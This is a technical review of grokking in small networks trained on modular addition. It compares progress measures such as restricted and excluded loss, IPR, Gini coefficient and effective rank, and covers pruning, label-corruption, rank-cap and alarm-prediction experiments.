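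Their theory explains why. Training minimises the loss plus β times a penalty, with a learning rate α. At first, the gradient of the loss is much larger than that of the penalty, so the network mainly fits its training examples. Once the loss is close to zero, its gradient nearly vanishes and the updates mainly reduce the penalty. Each step then moves the weights by an amount proportional to αβ, so reaching a solution with a low penalty takes a time proportional to 1/(αβ). Because this second phase reduces whichever quantity is in the penalty, the ordinary weight norm is a natural progress measure under weight decay, but there is no reason to expect it to fall under a different penalty.

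The weight norm can also fall without the model finding the correct solution. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues studied a simpler problem, recovering a list of mostly zeros from fewer measurements than the list has entries. With large starting values and weight decay alone, the error dropped abruptly as the norm fell, but the method never found the correct list. Weight decay had shrunk all the entries together, whereas most entries in the correct list are exactly zero. They call this "grokking without understanding". The problem is linear, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in modular addition.

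### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

Nanda and colleagues built their progress measures from the fully trained network, which adds modulo 113 using five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They measured how well each earlier checkpoint performed with only these frequencies and how well it performed without them.

The restricted loss is the network's loss after removing all but a few Fourier components from its output scores. For each candidate answer, the scores on all pairs of inputs (a, b) form a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 numbers, which a two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves along a and b. Nanda and colleagues kept the constant term and the terms that make up cos(2πk(a + b)/113) and sin(2πk(a + b)/113) for the five key frequencies k. Each frequency contributes four products, such as cos(2πka/113) · cos(2πkb/113), so they kept 20 wave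 terms in addition to the constant. The restricted loss can fall while the test loss is still high, because it leaves out most of the memorised scores that obscure the wave-based answer.

Restricting the trained network to its key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, because the other frequencies contributed only noise.

To compute the **excluded loss**, Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. A memorised answer for a single cell has its power spread over the whole spectrum, so removing 20 of 12,769 components takes away only 0.16% of it. The same removal almost completely eliminates an answer built from the key waves. The excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises once it stops relying on them.

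Nanda and colleagues used these two measures to divide training into three phases. Every update uses all the training examples, so each epoch is one step.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

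The wave-based method was therefore largely in place before the test loss improved. During circuit formation, the network contained both a partly working rule and memorised answers, and the memorised answers spoiled its predictions on unseen examples. Nanda and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to cleanup, when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which is consistent with this account.

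The boundary between circuit formation and cleanup is less sharp than their names suggest. Excluded loss measures how well the network fits the training examples once the key frequencies are removed. It rises during circuit formation, so the network is already losing some of its memorised answers in that phase.

#### Why the Gini coefficient moved late

Nanda and colleagues also measured Fourier sparsity directly. They took the Fourier transform of the embedding and of the matrix that maps neuron activity to scores, then calculated the Gini coefficient of the overall frequency sizes in each matrix. The coefficient stayed nearly flat during memorisation and rose sharply during cleanup, at about the time the test loss dropped.

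This late rise comes from the formula as well as the network. Suppose five of 56 frequencies share most of the power equally, and the other 51 share the rest equally.

| Power in the five main frequencies | Gini coefficient of amplitudes | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (all frequencies equal) | 0 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.82 | 0.20 |

When the five frequencies hold 90% of the power, the IPR has completed about four fifths of its rise and the Gini coefficient less than half. The many small amplitudes that remain keep the Gini coefficient low, so it is well suited to detecting cleanup. The IPR is better for following the growth of the dominant waves.

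#### Replication in 29 transformers

Mehendale and Chopra repeated the restricted and excluded loss measurements on their 29 grokked transformers, using a simpler calculation. For each pair of inputs, they kept or removed the waves of five key frequencies in the 97 scores and computed the loss on the training examples. They then recorded when each curve was halfway through its change within the 3,000 steps on either side of the run's onset.

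The restricted loss was halfway through its fall 1,966 ± 647 steps before the onset, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise 1,026 ± 646 steps before it (± standard deviation). This order agrees with Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the general method forms before the memorised part fades. However, Mehendale and Chopra assign the rise in the excluded loss to cleanup, while Nanda and colleagues assign it to circuit formation.

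The restricted loss probably began to fall well before the window, since it already averaged 2.09 at the start of the window, far below the 4.57 given by equal probabilities for all answers. By the onset it was 0.12. Over the same period, the excluded loss rose from 4.8 to 16.2. Without its key frequencies, the network went from doing about as badly as guessing on its training examples to assigning high probability to wrong answers.

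The lead of 1,000 to 2,000 steps is measured against the 95% threshold, so it is not necessarily a lead over test accuracy itself. Mean test accuracy was 16% at the start of the window and 82% at 500 steps before the onset. Someone with labelled test examples could have anticipated the improvement without Fourier analysis.

A more basic limitation is that both losses require knowing the key frequencies, which normally can't be identified until a run has finished. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that finding them took considerable manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on one task. Restricted and excluded loss are good for explaining a completed run, but they can't serve as a warning during a new one unless the key frequencies can be identified early.

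### Effective rank

The effective rank of a weight matrix falls when a few directions come to dominate it. Several research groups had noticed such a fall around the time of grokking, which raised the possibility that simplification causes generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra found that the fall comes too late to cause generalisation in their networks.

In the transformers, Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the ReLU layer. It fell twice. The first fall came early in every run, as weight decay removed the random starting weights, and it brought the rank down to about 60% of its initial value whether or not the network later grokked. Someone relying on effective rank alone could easily have mistaken this fall for a sign of generalisation, so they analysed only the steps after 4,000.

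The steepest point of the second fall came 905 ± 506 steps after the onset of grokking on average, whether the onset was early or late, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. The average lag was similar, at 850 steps, in the 15 transformers held out for testing. The fall began about 1,900 steps before the onset, but test accuracy had already risen to 34% on average by then, and 63% of the fall came after the onset.

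The failed runs support the link. After step 4,000, the effective rank fell by 60 ± 5% in transformers that grokked and by only 15 to 23% in the seven that didn't. Training time alone doesn't explain the low rank, because networks also differed at the same training step. At step 10,000, about 43 directions accounted for 99% of this matrix's squared size in the transformers that had already grokked, compared with about 77 in those that grokked later and 84 in the run that never grokked.

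The two-layer networks behaved differently. The effective rank of their first layer rose slightly before the onset, from 114.6 to about 116, and then fell to 104 by step 100,000. About 99% of this fall came after the onset. The rank fell fastest nearly 10,000 steps after the onset, when test accuracy had already been perfect for thousands of steps.

This late fall in effective rank happened because the strong directions grew, not because the weak ones shrank. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value roughly doubled, while the 63 weakest directions stayed about the same size. The optimiser setting that controls the weight norm also controls this growth. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the effective rank rose from 115.1 to 117.8. With a weight decay of 0.1, it fell by only 0.5% from its peak, yet all five networks grokked, so a two-layer network can generalise with almost no fall in effective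 rank.

Effective rank is a useful sign that a transformer has grokked, but it gives little or no advance warning. Low rank also doesn't appear to cause grokking, since limiting the rank from the start did not make it happen earlier.

### The measures compared

In the table, a "known solution" means the frequencies that the finished network uses. The IPR and the Gini coefficient don't require knowing these frequencies, but they do require the right Fourier transform for the task.

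| Measure | Needs held-out labels | Needs a known solution | Usual timing | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss and accuracy | No | No | Accuracy saturates early; loss may fall slightly faster during grokking | Accuracy is also perfect in runs that never grok |
| Test loss | Yes | No | Often rises first, then falls as the network generalises | The initial rise looks the same in failed runs |
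| Test accuracy | Yes | No | Jumps at grokking | Ignores margins; can rise through mirrored examples |
| Weight norm | No | No | Falls, grows or does both, depending on the setting | Depends on starting weights, penalty and optimiser |
| Restricted loss | No | Yes | Half-way down about 2,000 steps before the onset in transformers | Key frequencies are usually known only afterwards |
| Excluded loss | No | Yes | Half-way up about 1,000 steps before the onset in transformers | Key frequencies are usually known only afterwards |
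| Gini coefficient of Fourier amplitudes | No | No | Rises sharply during cleanup | Responds weakly while many small amplitudes remain |
| Effective rank | No | No | Falls fastest about 900 steps after the onset in transformers, and much later in two-layer networks | Falls early in every transformer as the starting weights decay |
| IPR | No | No | Starts to rise before the onset and may continue long after it | Also rises in runs that never grok |

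## Controlled experiments: corrupted labels, pruning and imposed sparsity

In observed training runs, the IPR and test accuracy rise together, but this correlation doesn't show that periodic neurons produce the right answers. To test whether they do, experimenters have put wrong answers into the training set, removed neurons from trained networks and forced weights to be sparse.

### Learning the rule from partly wrong answers

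Doshi and colleagues again trained their 500-neuron network on half of the table for p = 97, but replaced 35% of the training labels (about 1,650 of 4,704) with random numbers. The network can reproduce these labels only by memorising them, and it can answer the test examples, which all have correct labels, only by learning the addition rule. The experimenter can therefore measure memorisation and generalisation separately in the same network.

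Without weight decay, the network fitted nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still got close to 100% of the test examples right. On a corrupted example, its scores had two peaks, one at the correct answer and a higher one at the wrong label. The network had therefore memorised the wrong labels while retaining the general rule.

The histogram of per-neuron IPRs had two peaks in this network. Doshi and colleagues proposed that the high-IPR neurons carry out the addition and the low-IPR neurons store the corrupted labels. This fits the theory, since the useful part of a periodic neuron's output is the same for all input pairs with the same sum, whereas singling out one pair to store its corrupted label takes power at many frequencies. But the histogram can't show what the neurons in each group do.

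### Removing neurons by their IPR

Doshi and colleagues ranked the trained network's neurons by IPR and removed them one at a time, once starting from the lowest IPR and once from the highest.

| Neurons removed first | Accuracy on corrupted training labels | Accuracy on correct training labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR | Falls steadily | Stays high | Stays high |
| Highest IPR | Stays high for longer | Falls | Falls |

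When the lowest-IPR neurons were pruned first, overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of training examples with correct labels. The network no longer reproduced the wrong labels it had memorized, but it still followed the rule. Pruning in the reverse order destroyed its ability to follow the rule before its memorization. This contrast is good evidence that the two groups of neurons have different functions, because a general weakening of the network would have damaged both abilities in either order.

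A network trained with moderate weight decay had memorised only some of the corrupted labels, and removing its high-IPR neurons made it reproduce more of them. This was a further sign of competition between the groups. Without the periodic neurons contributing to the correct sums, the remaining neurons had more influence on the prediction.

A low IPR doesn't mean that a neuron only memorises, however. In the network without weight decay, test loss moved up and down as the low-IPR neurons were removed, although test accuracy stayed high. Doshi and colleagues explain that these neurons also help to cancel the unwanted terms that periodic neurons produce. Under strong weight decay, the periodic neurons cancel these terms themselves through small secondary peaks in their Fourier spectra, so an IPR slightly below the maximum can reflect useful power at a second frequency.

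Doshi and colleagues also counted how many neurons a network needs to keep generalising. They trained networks of 500 to 10,000 neurons, with 40 random seeds, and removed as many low-IPR neurons as possible. The number needed grew more slowly than the width, so wider networks could lose a larger fraction of their neurons. The mean IPR gives these dispensable neurons as much weight as the essential ones, so it is a poor way to compare networks of different widths.

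### Weight decay and dropout raise the histogram

Stronger weight decay made the network ignore the corrupted labels. Doshi and colleagues used four settings with 35% corruption:

| Weight decay | Corrupted training labels | Final test accuracy | IPR histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised | Near 100% | Two humps |
| 5 | Partly memorised | Near 100% | Shifted upwards |
| 15 | Ignored | 100% | Almost no low-IPR neurons |
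| 20 | Ignored | Reaches 100%, then falls to chance | Not reported |

With a weight decay of 15, training accuracy stopped near 65% while test accuracy reached 100%. On the corrupted examples, the network gave the true sum instead of the label it was trained on. With a weight decay of 20, the network first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero. The IPR doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, so such a collapse doesn't necessarily lower it.

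Dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, had a similar effect on the histogram. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. In a network of 500 neurons, about ten share each of the 48 frequencies, so losing a few changes little. Memorised answers lack this redundancy, so dropout favours periodic neurons. Very high dropout left too few active neurons to fit the training labels.

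Under both methods, the mean IPR rises and the network memorises less, but test accuracy was already near 100% without them. A higher mean IPR can therefore indicate less memorising without any improvement on unseen examples.

Wang and colleagues measured which training examples make periodic neurons grow. They trained 2,000 GELU neurons on 80% of the table for p = 113, with 10% of the labels corrupted. For the 100 neurons with the largest power share at one frequency, they split the force that the loss exerts on the size of the weights into a part from correct examples and a part from corrupted ones. Nearly all of the growth came from the correct examples, as one would expect if correct examples reinforce the same waves while random labels push in inconsistent directions and mostly cancel.

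Wang and colleagues' network needed weight decay to generalise. Without it, the network fitted every training label and had a test accuracy of 0%. With a small amount, it both memorised and generalised. A larger amount stopped it from fitting the corrupted labels, and a still larger one prevented it from learning. Doshi and colleagues' network may have generalised without weight decay because they used squared error as the loss function. When they switched to cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues used, their network also needed much more regularisation.

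### The batch-normalisation exception

Batch normalisation reduces memorising without changing the IPR histogram much. It standardises each neuron's activity over a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a factor learned for that neuron. Doshi and colleagues added it after the activation function in a network trained on 65% of the table with 20% of the labels corrupted. The network did not fit the corrupted labels, but it still had low-IPR neurons.

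The difference was in the learned factors, which were large for high-IPR neurons and small for low-IPR ones. So the network had scaled down the memorising neurons instead of making them periodic.

The mean IPR ignores the learned factors by which batch normalisation scales each neuron. Suppose half the neurons are periodic, with an IPR of 0.9, and the other half have an IPR of 0.05. The mean is 0.475. If the factors are 1 for the periodic neurons and 0.1 for the rest, the periodic neurons dominate the output, and a mean weighted by the factors is 0.82. An experimenter who uses batch normalisation should therefore weight each neuron's IPR by its learned factor, or at least plot the two against each other.

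Batch normalisation and batch size both influenced this experiment. The network trained on batches of 64 examples, and Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches discourage memorising even without normalisation. The strong correlation between the factors and the IPR still shows that batch normalisation distinguished the two groups.

### How far the result carries over

Doshi and colleagues repeated part of the study on one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks. Stronger weight decay again reduced memorising and shifted the IPR histogram of the input or embedding layer towards higher values. They didn't prune these networks, so the evidence linking IPR to function in them is correlational.

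Other results didn't transfer. Dropout mostly prevented both architectures from fitting their training labels. In the three-layer network, batch normalisation never stopped the memorising, and high-IPR neurons tended to appear near the output instead of the input. In the transformers, more attention heads raised the embedding's IPR, while using the same matrix for the embedding and the output lowered it. A single layer's IPR can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with generalisation.

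Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested pruning under harder conditions. They trained two-layer ReLU networks, 17 to 4,097 neurons wide, with cross-entropy on half of the table for p = 113, and corrupted up to 80% of the training labels. At 80% corruption, the correct training labels cover only 10% of the table.

Liu and Lu's pruning method ranks neurons by the IPR of their output weights, then keeps however many top-ranked neurons perform best on a separate set of correctly labelled examples. Pruning improved test accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but the gain was limited. In Doshi and colleagues' main experiment, test accuracy was already near 100% before pruning, so they could show only that the low-IPR neurons were unnecessary. Liu and Lu started from networks that label noise had made inaccurate, and removing whole neurons couldn't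 fully restore their accuracy.

The IPR also had no special advantage as a ranking. Liu and Lu compared it with neuron strength, which estimates the largest contribution a neuron can make to any score:

strength = max|w| · f(max|u| + max|v|)

Here u and v are the neuron's input lists, w is its output list and f is the activation function. Periodic neurons were usually also strong. For addition and subtraction, ranking neurons by strength worked about as well as ranking them by IPR, so some of the damage from removing high-IPR neurons may come from losing the strongest neurons.

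Strength was useful for multiplication, but the IPR was not. Liu and Lu took the Fourier transform of the weights with the numbers in ordinary order. Ordering them by exponent, as *Grokking Modular Polynomials* does, might make the IPR useful again.

### Keeping one frequency instead of removing neurons

Frequency filtration, as Liu and Lu call it, worked far better than pruning. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the output list, kept that frequency in all three lists and deleted everything else. This brought test accuracy close to 100%, even in networks trained with 80% wrong labels. A network built from the deleted parts reproduced many of the corrupted labels and contributed little to test accuracy.

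The rule and the memorised answers therefore share neurons. For example, a neuron with 30% of its power at one frequency and the rest spread evenly over the other 55 has an IPR of only about 0.10, counting each frequency once, so pruning would remove it early. Filtration would keep its main wave, which has 55% of the amplitude of a pure cosine with the same total power. When Liu and Lu pruned first and filtered afterwards, they recovered much less accuracy than by filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained useful waves.

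Each neuron may have learned little of the rule, because filtration adds up weak evidence from thousands of neurons. Suppose a squared network has 4,097 pure cosines of equal size, and its phase alignment, measured as the average of cos D, is only 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. The useful terms still add up to about 410 at the correct answer, while the unwanted terms typically contribute about 70, so the network would get more than 99% of the cells right. Near-perfect accuracy after filtration therefore shows that training had aligned the phases to some degree, but not that the individual neurons were close to the exact solution. Liu and Lu found that the phases fit the exact solution less well when more labels were wrong.

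*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports an even larger contrast. Its ReLU networks trained with heavy label noise had a test accuracy of 0.40%, while idealised networks built from the phases of their dominant waves reached 95.8%. The same procedure gave substantial accuracy at checkpoints where the network had fitted its training examples but not yet generalised. The construction supplies the clean waveform, so this accuracy measures the information in the phases and is weak evidence of what the trained network can do by itself.

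These results make a low mean IPR weaker evidence that a network has learned nothing about the rule. The network may have learned a good deal about it, with memorised answers masking what it learned.

Liu and Lu also tried filtration on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the matrix that produces the scores. This experiment provides some of the causal evidence that the earlier transformer experiments lacked.

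| Accuracy on | Before filtration | After filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct training labels | 100% | 98.1% |
| Corrupted training labels | 100% | 36.8% |
| Test examples | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The intervention removed most of the memorised wrong answers and improved generalisation, though by less than in the two-layer networks. Because it kept 20 of 56 frequencies, much of the memorised material could also have survived.

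### Training with a Fourier sparsity penalty

Researchers apply pruning and filtration to trained networks. To find out whether sparsity helps a network generalise in the first place, they have to impose it during training.

In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani penalized the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and output matrices. They report that this penalty bypasses grokking and lets models train up to three times faster.

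An ℓ1 penalty favours sparse spectra because it pulls equally hard on large and small coefficients, and can take weak ones all the way to zero. Weight decay pulls on each coefficient in proportion to its size, so its pull weakens as the coefficient shrinks. For weights with a given ℓ2 norm, the ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the Fourier ratio, so the penalty is 41% higher for two equally strong frequencies than for one.

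The penalty also changed how networks trained on several tasks at once store them. Dalal and colleagues found that models trained on addition and subtraction use the same frequencies for both. Models trained on addition and multiplication mix two different spectra in the same embedding coordinates, which makes it hard to alter one task without disturbing the other. Applying the penalty to groups of coordinates separated the two spectra.

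The speed-up is the most direct evidence that pushing weights towards Fourier sparsity can bring generalisation forward, but it doesn't show that the rise in the IPR during an ordinary run causes that run to generalise. The penalty builds in knowledge of the solution, because the experimenter chooses the Fourier basis already knowing that the solution consists of waves. The penalty also shrinks the weights, since halving every coefficient halves the penalty but leaves the IPR unchanged. A penalty of matched strength in a randomly rotated basis would separate these effects. If it gave the same speed-up, the gain would come from shrinkage or from sparsity in general.

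### Capping the rank

Mehendale and Chopra imposed a different kind of simplicity by limiting the rank of a weight matrix W, which is the number of linearly independent columns it has. They wrote W as a product AB, in which A has only r columns and B only r rows, so its rank can't exceed r throughout training.

This changes more than the rank, because training two factors isn't equivalent to training their product. Mehendale and Chopra therefore compared each cap with a control that also used two factors but made them wide enough to allow full rank. They capped the rank of two transformer matrices, the input matrix of the ReLU layer and the embedding. They ran each setting five times for at most 25,000 steps and used the usual 95% threshold for the onset.

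| Matrix | Inner size r | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factors | None | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| ReLU-layer input | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
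| | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

Capping the ReLU layer's input matrix never reliably sped up grokking, and tight caps made grokking less likely. Capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. Some mean onsets in capped runs are earlier than the control's, but these means exclude the runs that failed to grok, so they don't show a speed-up. Four of five runs grokked with the embedding capped at 24, but only one did at the looser cap of 32, which suggests that five runs per setting are too few to rank individual caps.

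In most of these failures, the cap was large enough for the final solution. The finished transformer needs only about 8 directions of its embedding and 13 of the ReLU layer's input matrix to keep 99% of its test accuracy. But 3,000 steps before the onset, its outputs depended on 27 to 53 directions of each matrix that Mehendale and Chopra measured. A cap that leaves enough room for the final solution may therefore still remove directions that the network uses while learning it.

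The two-layer network shows why the control matters. With an ordinary first layer, it grokked at about step 12,500. In the control, which wrote that layer as two factors with no rank limit, it grokked at step 1,667. Rank caps of 64 and 32 delayed grokking to steps 2,450 and 4,133, and networks with caps of 16 or less didn't grok within 100,000 steps. The cap of 32 therefore made grokking take more than twice as long as in the control, but a comparison with only the ordinary network would have suggested that low rank makes grokking three times faster. Any speed-up from an altered training method could be misattributed in the same way, including the threefold gain from the Fourier penalty.

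The transformer's control already favours low rank, because weight decay on two factors acts like a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. This pressure is strong at the transformer's weight decay of 1.0 and negligible in the two-layer network. The transformer comparison therefore tests the effect of adding a hard limit to an existing pressure towards low rank. Mehendale and Chopra ran a more direct test in the two-layer network by penalising the singular values of an ordinary first layer. The penalty lowered the effective rank well before grokking, from about 116 to 79 at step 11,500, and delayed the onset of grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200.

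These interventions, together with the timing of the fall in effective rank, make it unlikely that low rank causes grokking in these networks. The interventions don't test whether Fourier sparsity causes it.

### Why low rank is not Fourier sparsity

Low rank limits how many directions a whole matrix uses, whereas the IPR measures how many frequencies each neuron's weight list contains. A matrix can have low rank without a high IPR, and vice versa. If 128 neurons all have the same random weight list, the matrix has rank 1, but every neuron has the low IPR of random weights. If the neurons are pure cosines spread over all 48 frequencies with varied phases, every neuron has the maximum IPR, but the matrix can have full rank.

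Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer networks come close to the second case. With a weight decay of 0.1, the neurons became almost perfectly periodic, with a final mean IPR of 0.476 (a pure cosine scores 0.5). The matrix as a whole stayed close to full rank, with a final effective rank of 116.7 out of 128, slightly higher than at the start of training.

The two properties are linked when the whole network uses few frequencies. A wave of any phase is a combination of one cosine and one sine, so each frequency in an embedding needs two directions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Rangamani, 2025) found exactly this count in a network that reads a, b and "=" one after another and adds modulo 113. The network used six frequencies, and its embedding and output matrix each needed 12 directions for perfect accuracy. The output matrix's 12 directions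 formed six pairs, each dominated by a single frequency. Other runs used six to eight frequencies, and each matrix always had twice as many significant directions as there were frequencies.

In a two-layer network with separate weights for a and b, each frequency needs four directions in the first layer. A cap of 32 directions therefore allows eight frequencies, and a cap of 16 allows four, while Mehendale and Chopra's ordinary networks use about 45 frequencies. The cap limits how many different frequencies the network can use, but it does not push individual neurons to be periodic.

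Too few frequencies can be harmful, as Rangamani showed by deleting them from the output matrix. Removing any one of the six left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them cumulatively gave the following results:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

The network had some spare frequencies but still needed several. A sparsity penalty strong enough to leave only two or three would probably prevent it from solving the task, even though its weights would look very sparse.

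A Fourier penalty also favours the useful waves from the start, whereas a rank cap of 24 allows any 24 directions, including ones that only help with memorising, so the useful waves must still be learned. One could compare an embedding restricted to 12 fixed frequencies, which span 24 directions, with embeddings restricted to 24 fixed random directions. Both would have the same maximum rank, so any difference in the onset would come from the Fourier structure.

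## Prediction tests: does a rising ratio announce generalisation?

An early signal could help an experimenter predict whether a run will ever generalise, predict when it will, or detect that the change has begun. The first would let them abandon hopeless runs, and the last would let them, for instance, save more checkpoints for later study. A measure can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for the others. Restricted loss, for example, shows that the change has begun but can't be used to forecast a new run.

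### What a fair test requires

The lead time of an alarm is the number of steps between the alarm and the onset of grokking. A long lead time proves little by itself, because a rule that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time and never misses a run that groks. Its failure shows only in runs that never generalise, where every alarm is false. A test therefore needs to include such runs and report both the lead time and the false-alarm rate for the same rule.

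The experimenter also has to fix the rule beforehand, because many measures look predictive if one picks the threshold after seeing the results. *ILDR* (2026) takes its threshold from one training run and keeps it for all experiments. Its detector triggers when a geometric measure exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. However, the measure uses up to 1,500 held-out test examples, and someone who has labels for these can also track test accuracy.

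In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) adds two requirements. The first is to use controls that can't succeed, for example because the experimenter removed the examples from which the network would have learned the ability. These are better than ordinary failed runs, some of which merely stopped too early, so an alarm in them may have been right. The second is to report lead time together with how well the alarms rank the runs from earliest to latest, because a rule that detects the change while it is happening ranks the runs perfectly but gives no warning.

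### The IPR alarm

Mehendale and Chopra tested the IPR as an alarm that needs no test examples. They computed the mean and standard deviation of the IPR over an early baseline window of training, and the alarm went off once the IPR rose more than three standard deviations above that mean. They tried windows of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, and applied similar rules to other measures, including the spectral IPR and the gradient norm.

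The controls were the five two-layer networks trained on shuffled answers and the seven transformers that memorised without grokking. In the table, an alarm is early if it came before the onset at 95% test accuracy. The "At window end" column counts the grokking runs in which the alarm sounded at the first measurement after the window.

| Network and measure | Window, in steps | Early alarms | At window end | False alarms | Median lead, in steps |
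|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, IPR | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Two-layer, gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Transformer, IPR | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
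| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
| Transformer, spectral IPR | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 3,125 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,625 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 14 | 3 of 7 | 750 |

With the longest window, only nine transformers could have an early alarm, because the other five had grokked before the window closed.

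The IPR alarm was triggered in every run that grokked, but also in all 12 controls, so it does not predict whether a run will generalise.

In the two-layer networks, a rising ratio does not predict when generalisation will happen either. The median lead was always 12,500 steps minus the length of the window, so the experimenter's choice of window determined the warning time. With the shorter windows, the alarm came before the networks memorised their training examples at about step 9,100. Similarly, lengthening the transformer alarm's window from 2,500 to 5,000 steps shortened the median lead by 2,375 steps.

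The length of the window strongly affects when the alarm occurs. Suppose a quantity rises in a straight line from the start of training. Over a window of length W, its mean is half its rise over the window, and its standard deviation is about 0.29 of that rise. The threshold, which is the mean plus three standard deviations, is then 0.5 + 3 × 0.29, or about 1.37 times the rise, and the line reaches it at 1.37 × W. A window of 2,500 steps gives an alarm at about step 3,400, whether the line is steep or nearly flat. A quantity that grows as the square of time crosses its threshold sooner, at 1.11 × W. The rule thus detects almost any steady rise soon after the window ends, however small it is, and the theory predicts that the IPR rises slowly at first and then ever faster.

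### What an alarm does to the odds

How much an alarm should change one's expectations depends on the ratio of two rates:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (share of grokking runs with an alarm) / (share of failed runs with an alarm)

Fourteen of the 21 transformers in this test grokked, so the chance of grokking was two thirds before any alarm. With the shorter windows, the IPR alarm sounded in all 21 runs, so the chance of grokking after an alarm was still two thirds. If it had sounded in every run that grokked but only half of those that didn't, the chance would have risen to 80%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would have risen to 95%. An alarm that sounds in every run also can't identify runs that won't grok.

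The alarm sounded in all seven controls, but this doesn't prove that it sounds in every failed run. If the true false-alarm rate were below 65%, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. Even at 65%, an alarm would raise the chance of grokking only from 67% to 75%.

The spectral IPR did a little better with the longest window. Of the 16 transformers that had not grokked by step 10,000, nine (56%) did so later. The alarm went off in all nine and in three of the seven controls, so nine of its 12 alarms (75%) were correct. The median lead was only 750 steps, when test accuracy in these transformers is usually rising fast. In the two-layer networks, the spectral IPR and the effective rank usually changed only after the onset, with median lags of 8,000 to 23,500 steps.

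### The gradient norm

In the table row for a window of 5,000 steps, the gradient norm gave an early alarm in all 15 two-layer networks and no false alarm in the five controls. There are three reasons to be cautious about this apparent success.

The rule raised no false alarms in the five controls, but that sample is too small to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A rule with a true rate of 45% would produce the same result about 5% of the time, so the data are compatible with any rate up to roughly that value.

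The number of attempts is another reason for caution. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold on the two-layer networks, and this was the only one that detected every run early without a false alarm. If a worthless rule had an even chance of raising a false alarm in each control, it would raise none in all five once in 32 times, so about two of 63 independent rules would do so. The 63 combinations were not independent, so this is only a rough guide. But with the neighbouring windows, the gradient norm raised false alarms in five and three of the five controls, which supports the suspicion that the result was due to chance. Mehendale and Chopra call the result exploratory.

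The alarm also comes late. A median lead of 2,500 steps puts it near step 10,000, when mean test accuracy was already 37%, so at best it can detect that generalisation has begun. A new experiment that fixes this one rule in advance and includes a few dozen controls would show whether it can detect this.

### Why the IPR alarm sounds in failed runs

The test shows that the false alarms happen but not why. Several explanations are plausible, and they may apply to different networks.

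The false alarms may occur because the threshold is too low. The rule uses the standard deviation of one network's IPR during the baseline window, which can be tiny because the IPR is an average over 128 lists. Suppose the average is 0.0200 with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The alarm would sound at 0.0203, whereas nearly periodic two-layer networks end at almost 0.5. If the low threshold is the cause, an alarm at a fixed level such as 0.1 could have fewer false alarms. The detector test is evidence against alarms triggered by a rise above baseline, but a higher threshold might still separate the two groups early enough to be useful.

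The Fourier weights may also really have become more concentrated during memorisation, at least in the transformers. These were trained on correct answers, which reinforce waves even in a network that has not generalised. He et al. saw the IPR rise while accuracy on genuinely new sums was still zero.

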